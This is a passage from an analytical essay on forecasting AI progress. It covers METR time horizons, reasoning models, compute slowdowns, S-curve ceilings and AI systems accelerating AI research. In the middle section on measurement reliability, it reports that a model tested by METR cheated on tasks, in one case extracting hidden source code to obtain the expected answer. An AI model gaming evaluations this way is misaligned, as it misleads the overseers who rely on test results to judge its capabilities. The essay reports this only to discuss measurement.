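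Scores calculated afterwards still show how soon the break would have become visible. On the ECI, o1-mini scored 136.6, which beat the previous record of 130 by about a year's progress at the old rate. But the 90% prediction interval that Epoch later drew around the non-reasoning trend ran from about 127 to 138 that week, so a single model with this score did not prove a break. The full version of o1 gave a much clearer sign in December 2024, when it scored 142.7 and the interval was about 129 to 139.

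On METR's measure, the first reasoning model, o1-preview, looked ordinary. Its horizon was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. In October 2024 an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The margins of error were wide, and o1-preview's horizon could have been anywhere between 12 and 41 minutes. Reasoning models pulled clearly ahead only with o3, which had a horizon of about 90 minutes in April 2025.

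Kwa and colleagues noticed early that the trend might have sped up since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, they based this on six data points and estimated a doubling time of three to five months. Later measurements supported it. But Kwa and colleagues inferred the change from measurements, which is easier than predicting one from knowledge of a training method.

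### Forecasts made on the strength of the method

In 2025 several people expected reinforcement learning to bring a surge in AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) compares such an expectation with what happened. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and some were training much larger models than before. If all of this worked, models might have had an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025.

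GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer term. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without a very large jump. The data also fit a one-off boost from o3 followed by progress at close to the old pace.

Only part of the surge came. The full version of o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. At one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would have reached about 84 minutes by the release of GPT-5. The actual figure, 137 minutes, is a little over a quarter of the way from 84 minutes to eight hours on a logarithmic scale. In the formula for combining a rule with a person's forecast, c would have been about 0.28. This is a single case, and Greenblatt had treated eight hours as a plausible outcome,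 not the most likely one. Still, this is what one would expect if people see correctly which way a new method will push a trend but overestimate how far.

Greenblatt then moved back towards the trend and forecast doublings of about 170 days for the next two years. The estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to about 15%. This correction may have gone too far. At 170 days per doubling, the best horizon would have been about seven hours in May 2026. That month METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were approaching or passing 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

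Other forecasters expected the effect of reasoning training to run out. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months but predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it made up a small share of their computing. A commenter added that growth in the 80% time horizon, a stricter measure, already seemed to have slowed after o3. The mechanism is plausible, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's estimate suggested the opposite. The forecast could still prove right in 2027.

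Ge and colleagues suggested in February 2026 that progress might level off soon, although they presented this as a challenge to confident extrapolation and not as a rigorous forecast. They fitted one S-curve to METR's data, and it was steepest on 6 June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at its steepest point. The best models at that date had time horizons of around 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of little more than three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and was not in their data, had a measured time horizon of almost five hours. METR had warned against trusting such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

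These forecasts erred in both directions. People who expected a surge overestimated how much of it would come within eight months, and people who expected the old pace to return have so far been too early or wrong. All of them reasoned carefully about how training works, but none had an earlier case of the same kind from which to judge how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

### How reasoning models compare with the professor's leg

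In September 2024, reasoning models clearly had only one of Meehl's four marks. Anyone could check that OpenAI had released models trained in a new way and that these models did much better on some tests. Even this was less definite than a broken leg, because other companies kept their training methods partly secret and there was no clear line between reasoning models and other models.

The link between the new method and a faster trend was far from certain. Earlier inventions had appeared without changing the seven-month doubling time, and nobody had seen large-scale reinforcement learning change the pace of language model progress before. The effect was large in mathematics and programming but undetectable in WeirdML, and it depended on having a capable model to train and on how much computing power companies would use. Forecasting its size required theories about the returns from more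 training, which informed researchers still dispute.

Reasoning models were not a broken leg. They did bring a structural break, at least in mathematics and code, but people could establish this only by measuring the models that followed. A doctor's report about the professor is enough to bring the forecast close to zero before the evening begins. The release of o1-preview justified only a modestly higher forecast, more room for a surprise on the upper side, and a plan to refit the line as soon as a few more reasoning models had results. A forecaster who did that would have started adjusting the line in December 2024, with the full version of o1, and would have had good grounds for a new one by summer 2025.

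## Exceptions now proposed to AI trends

Forecasters have had a steeper trend line to extend since the first reasoning models appeared, but people already offer reasons why AI progress may depart from it. Some expect computing power to run short or progress to reach a ceiling. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research and speed up progress further.

### Where the trend stands

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task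 they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, it would have been between ten and eleven hours by November 2026.

METR's older data are roughly consistent with this. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's trend line for models released after 2023 doubles every 129 days (4.2 months), with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a month (about 167 hours) would take about seven months at the new pace and 14 at the old one.

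The measurements have become less reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert lists three possible horizons for the model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the present pace.

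Even small corrections now affect the trend. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had made the trend line too steep. The fix lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

### Slower growth of computing power

AI companies have multiplied their computing power year after year, and they cannot keep doing so at the same rate indefinitely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much a slowdown would delay progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need computing power. If "growth" means the yearly rise in the logarithm of a quantity, then

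growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training computing + growth of efficiency)

growth of efficiency = r × growth of experimental computing

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about .45 and use an estimate of about .95 for r. If companies expand training and experiments at the same rate, the horizon grows .45 × 1.95, or about .89, times as fast as computing power. For the horizon to double every seven months, computing power must then grow about 3.8-fold a year. If computing power only doubled each year, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

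The forecast depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose in a nearly straight line as computing power increased about 10,000-fold, although it flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which its computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The best models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than simple extrapolation implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was already further off, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow years.

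Recent progress has been faster than these dates imply. In the model, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months only if computing power grows about 14-fold a year, and OpenAI's forecasts did not include such growth. Unless computing power grew far faster than planned, each increase in it has brought more progress than the model predicts. The slowdown would also come too late to delay a one-month horizon by much. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours in April 2026. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work around the start of 2028, when the slowdown is due to begin. A slowdown would matter much more for tasks that take a person a year.

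Slower growth in computing power is therefore a plausible reason to lower long-range forecasts, but it is not a broken-leg case. The slowdown has not happened yet, companies can change their spending plans, and its effect depends on a disputed theory of where better methods come from. Every AI model also has a training budget, so researchers can estimate the effect of computing power from past cases, and it belongs in the statistical rule, as past heroin use does in a rule for parolees.

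### A ceiling on progress

Ge and colleagues offer a different reason to expect a slowdown. Their single S-curve, fitted to METR's data in February 2026, implied that AI time horizons would level off at little more than three hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month, and METR estimates its time horizon at about 12 hours. The margin of error is wide, but even its lower end is above five hours.

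Their second curve has two parts, one for the basic capability of language models and one for what reasoning training adds. On this curve, basic capability grew fastest in November 2024, and the contribution of reasoning was due to grow fastest on 6 June 2026. The curve stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then falls behind it. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, the seven-month trend reaches about six hours in June 2026. If basic capability had almost stopped growing by then, the two-part curve would level off at no more than about twice that, or 12 hours. METR measured horizons of a working week, which are far above 12 hours, but it used a new set of tasks.

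Part of the problem is how Ge and colleagues judged the fit. Their single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, and they calculated both in minutes instead of logarithms. On that scale, missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds 324 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-4's five-minute horizon adds only 25. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the last few models, which any short stretch of curve can fit. Ge and colleagues say that their comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous.

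Ge and colleagues' broader argument, that exponential growth needs a steady supply of breakthroughs, does not depend on these dates. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. That makes the argument hard to refute, since anyone can later attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough. It is also hard to use, because data from before a slowdown are little help in estimating where growth will level off.

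### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for a steeper trend line is that AI systems now do part of the work that produces better AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures don't measure how much the agents speed up research, since the tasks they fail may hold up the rest.

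METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the effect on progress directly, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the headline figure and notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can hardly check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

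Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. But better methods depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the pace of improvement varies with the square root of each, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

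Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour, allowing for uncertainty, then raises the figure to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

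According to Cotra, if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 AI will do research so well that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's assessment, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50% chance before 2029.

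People disagree about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before. The second remains doubtful, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, and some improvements may appear only when companies train larger models. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress without such a shortage rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

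This dispute also affects the computing-power model, because Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main version that only experiments improve methods, so extra labour from AI has no effect. If AI labour has caused most of a doubling at Anthropic, that assumption is wrong. In a variant that includes human labour, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but human labour grows slowly, and AI labour might grow faster.

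A forecaster also has to avoid counting research automation twice. AI systems helped to build the most recent models in METR's trend, so the 3.6-month doubling time already includes some of the effect of automation. A steeper line is justified only if that effect keeps growing faster than it has so far. The evidence for a current speed-up is fairly good, but the forecasts for 2027 also require Davidson's second and third steps to hold.

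### New training methods and larger models

Some of the same acceleration may have come from a new model rather than from automated research. In November 2026 the pseudonymous commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart for Anthropic in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). dprkay suspects a substantial jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos family, followed by a moderate acceleration from using Mythos internally. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump fits quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

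This reading implies slower progress from now on. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, and an acceleration of 1.63 instead of 1.9 would give about 25. After three months the two projections would differ by only one point. Two models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same one have scores further apart than that, so the published data do little to separate the readings, and it may take a year or more of new models to tell them apart. The comment is short and is one person's interpretation of a handful of scores.

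Davidson makes a related claim about training, that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well, and would have happened without extra research effort. On this view, a new method can shift the trend by itself. By contrast, Ge and colleagues expected the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning to fade after mid-2026 unless something replaced it.

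A new architecture proposed as an exception raises the same problem that reasoning models did in September 2024. Forecasters can confirm its release at once, but until several models that use it have results, they can only use theory to guess its effect on the trend.

### Tasks whose success is hard to check

In its November update, METR also tested AI models on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the results. The models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs had still improved over the past year. METR rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5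 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

These results do not contradict the time-horizon trend, because METR fitted it to a different kind of work. METR built its standard tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Applying the trend to research judgment is like using the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide in a country where nobody has tested it. Declining to apply the trend to research judgment does not override it, because it does not cover such work.

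The trend may still help predict how fast such work will improve. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, although the horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster might therefore use the trend's doubling time but not its starting level.

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the doubling time does not carry over. Naam compares time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations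 of METR's chart implied.

The growth rate is less certain than the level, which is hard to dispute. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which nearly triples the odds. For the recent models that Metavert lists, METR's 80% horizons are roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% horizons, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If success falls at the same rate on OpenAI's tasks, the horizon there doubled every three to five months, much as it did on METR's. But staff may have handed over different kinds of tasks in October than in March, and OpenAI's tasks may not follow METR's curve.

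Naam's 80% standard is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A model could then improve greatly on most of its work while its 80% horizon barely moved.

Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasts of automated AI research depend partly on such tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

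### Measured quantities and contested theories

None of the proposed exceptions has all four marks of a broken leg. The table shows which marks the facts behind each exception have, and whether each fact could become a variable in a trend model.

| Proposed exception | Checkable | Near-perfect link | Independent of other factors | No doubtful theory | Possible variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
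| Slower growth of computing power | Once it happens | No | No | No | Yes, with existing data |
| A ceiling | Only afterwards | By definition | Unknown | No | No |
| AI that speeds up research | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, if companies publish data |
| A new method or larger model | Yes, once released | No | No | No | After several models |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Yes, with a separate trend |

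The exception based on computing power has the strongest support from measurement, but the effect of computing power on the horizon lacks that support. The speed-up at Anthropic was also measured, but the share due to AI is partly a guess, and the forecast that the speed-up will compound is theoretical. The weaker results on judgment tasks were measured too, and they limit what the trend applies to but don't show where it will bend.

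The record gives some support to people who stay with the trend. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March the forecast already looked much too low. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about a working week. A forecaster who extended the faster trend fitted to recent models would have come closer than one who expected a return to the old pace. METR also judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, although it could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

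The exceptions also have opposite effects, so acting on only one is risky. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about 100-fold in two years. If scarce computing power halved the rate of doubling and automated research doubled it, the two effects would cancel out. A forecaster who allowed only for the computing shortage would then predict tenfold growth, a tenth of the true figure, while one who allowed only for automation would predict 10,000-fold growth, 100 times too high.

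The case for departing from the trend is strongest at long range. The date predicts AI progress only because computing power, research effort and the supply of new methods have all grown steadily with time. A forecaster who knows that growth in one of them will change has a reason to expect the trend line to bend. The sociologist could test the cinema equation on 250 new people, but the only way to test a five-year forecast of AI progress is to wait. The choice of trend line also matters more at long range. Over three years, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 1,000-fold growth, while one of 7 months gives about 35-fold growth.

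One response is to replace the date with the things that drive progress:

log₂ h = a + c × log₂(computing power) + d × log₂(research labour)

This turns an argument about exceptions into one about the values of c and d, which new data can correct. It helps only if the inputs are easier to forecast than the horizon. Computing power probably is, because companies plan data centres years ahead, but research labour is not, because it now includes work by the models whose progress the equation is meant to forecast. It is also hard to estimate c and d separately, because there are so few record-setting models and both inputs are rising together. Better estimates would need the kind of internal evidence that METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish.
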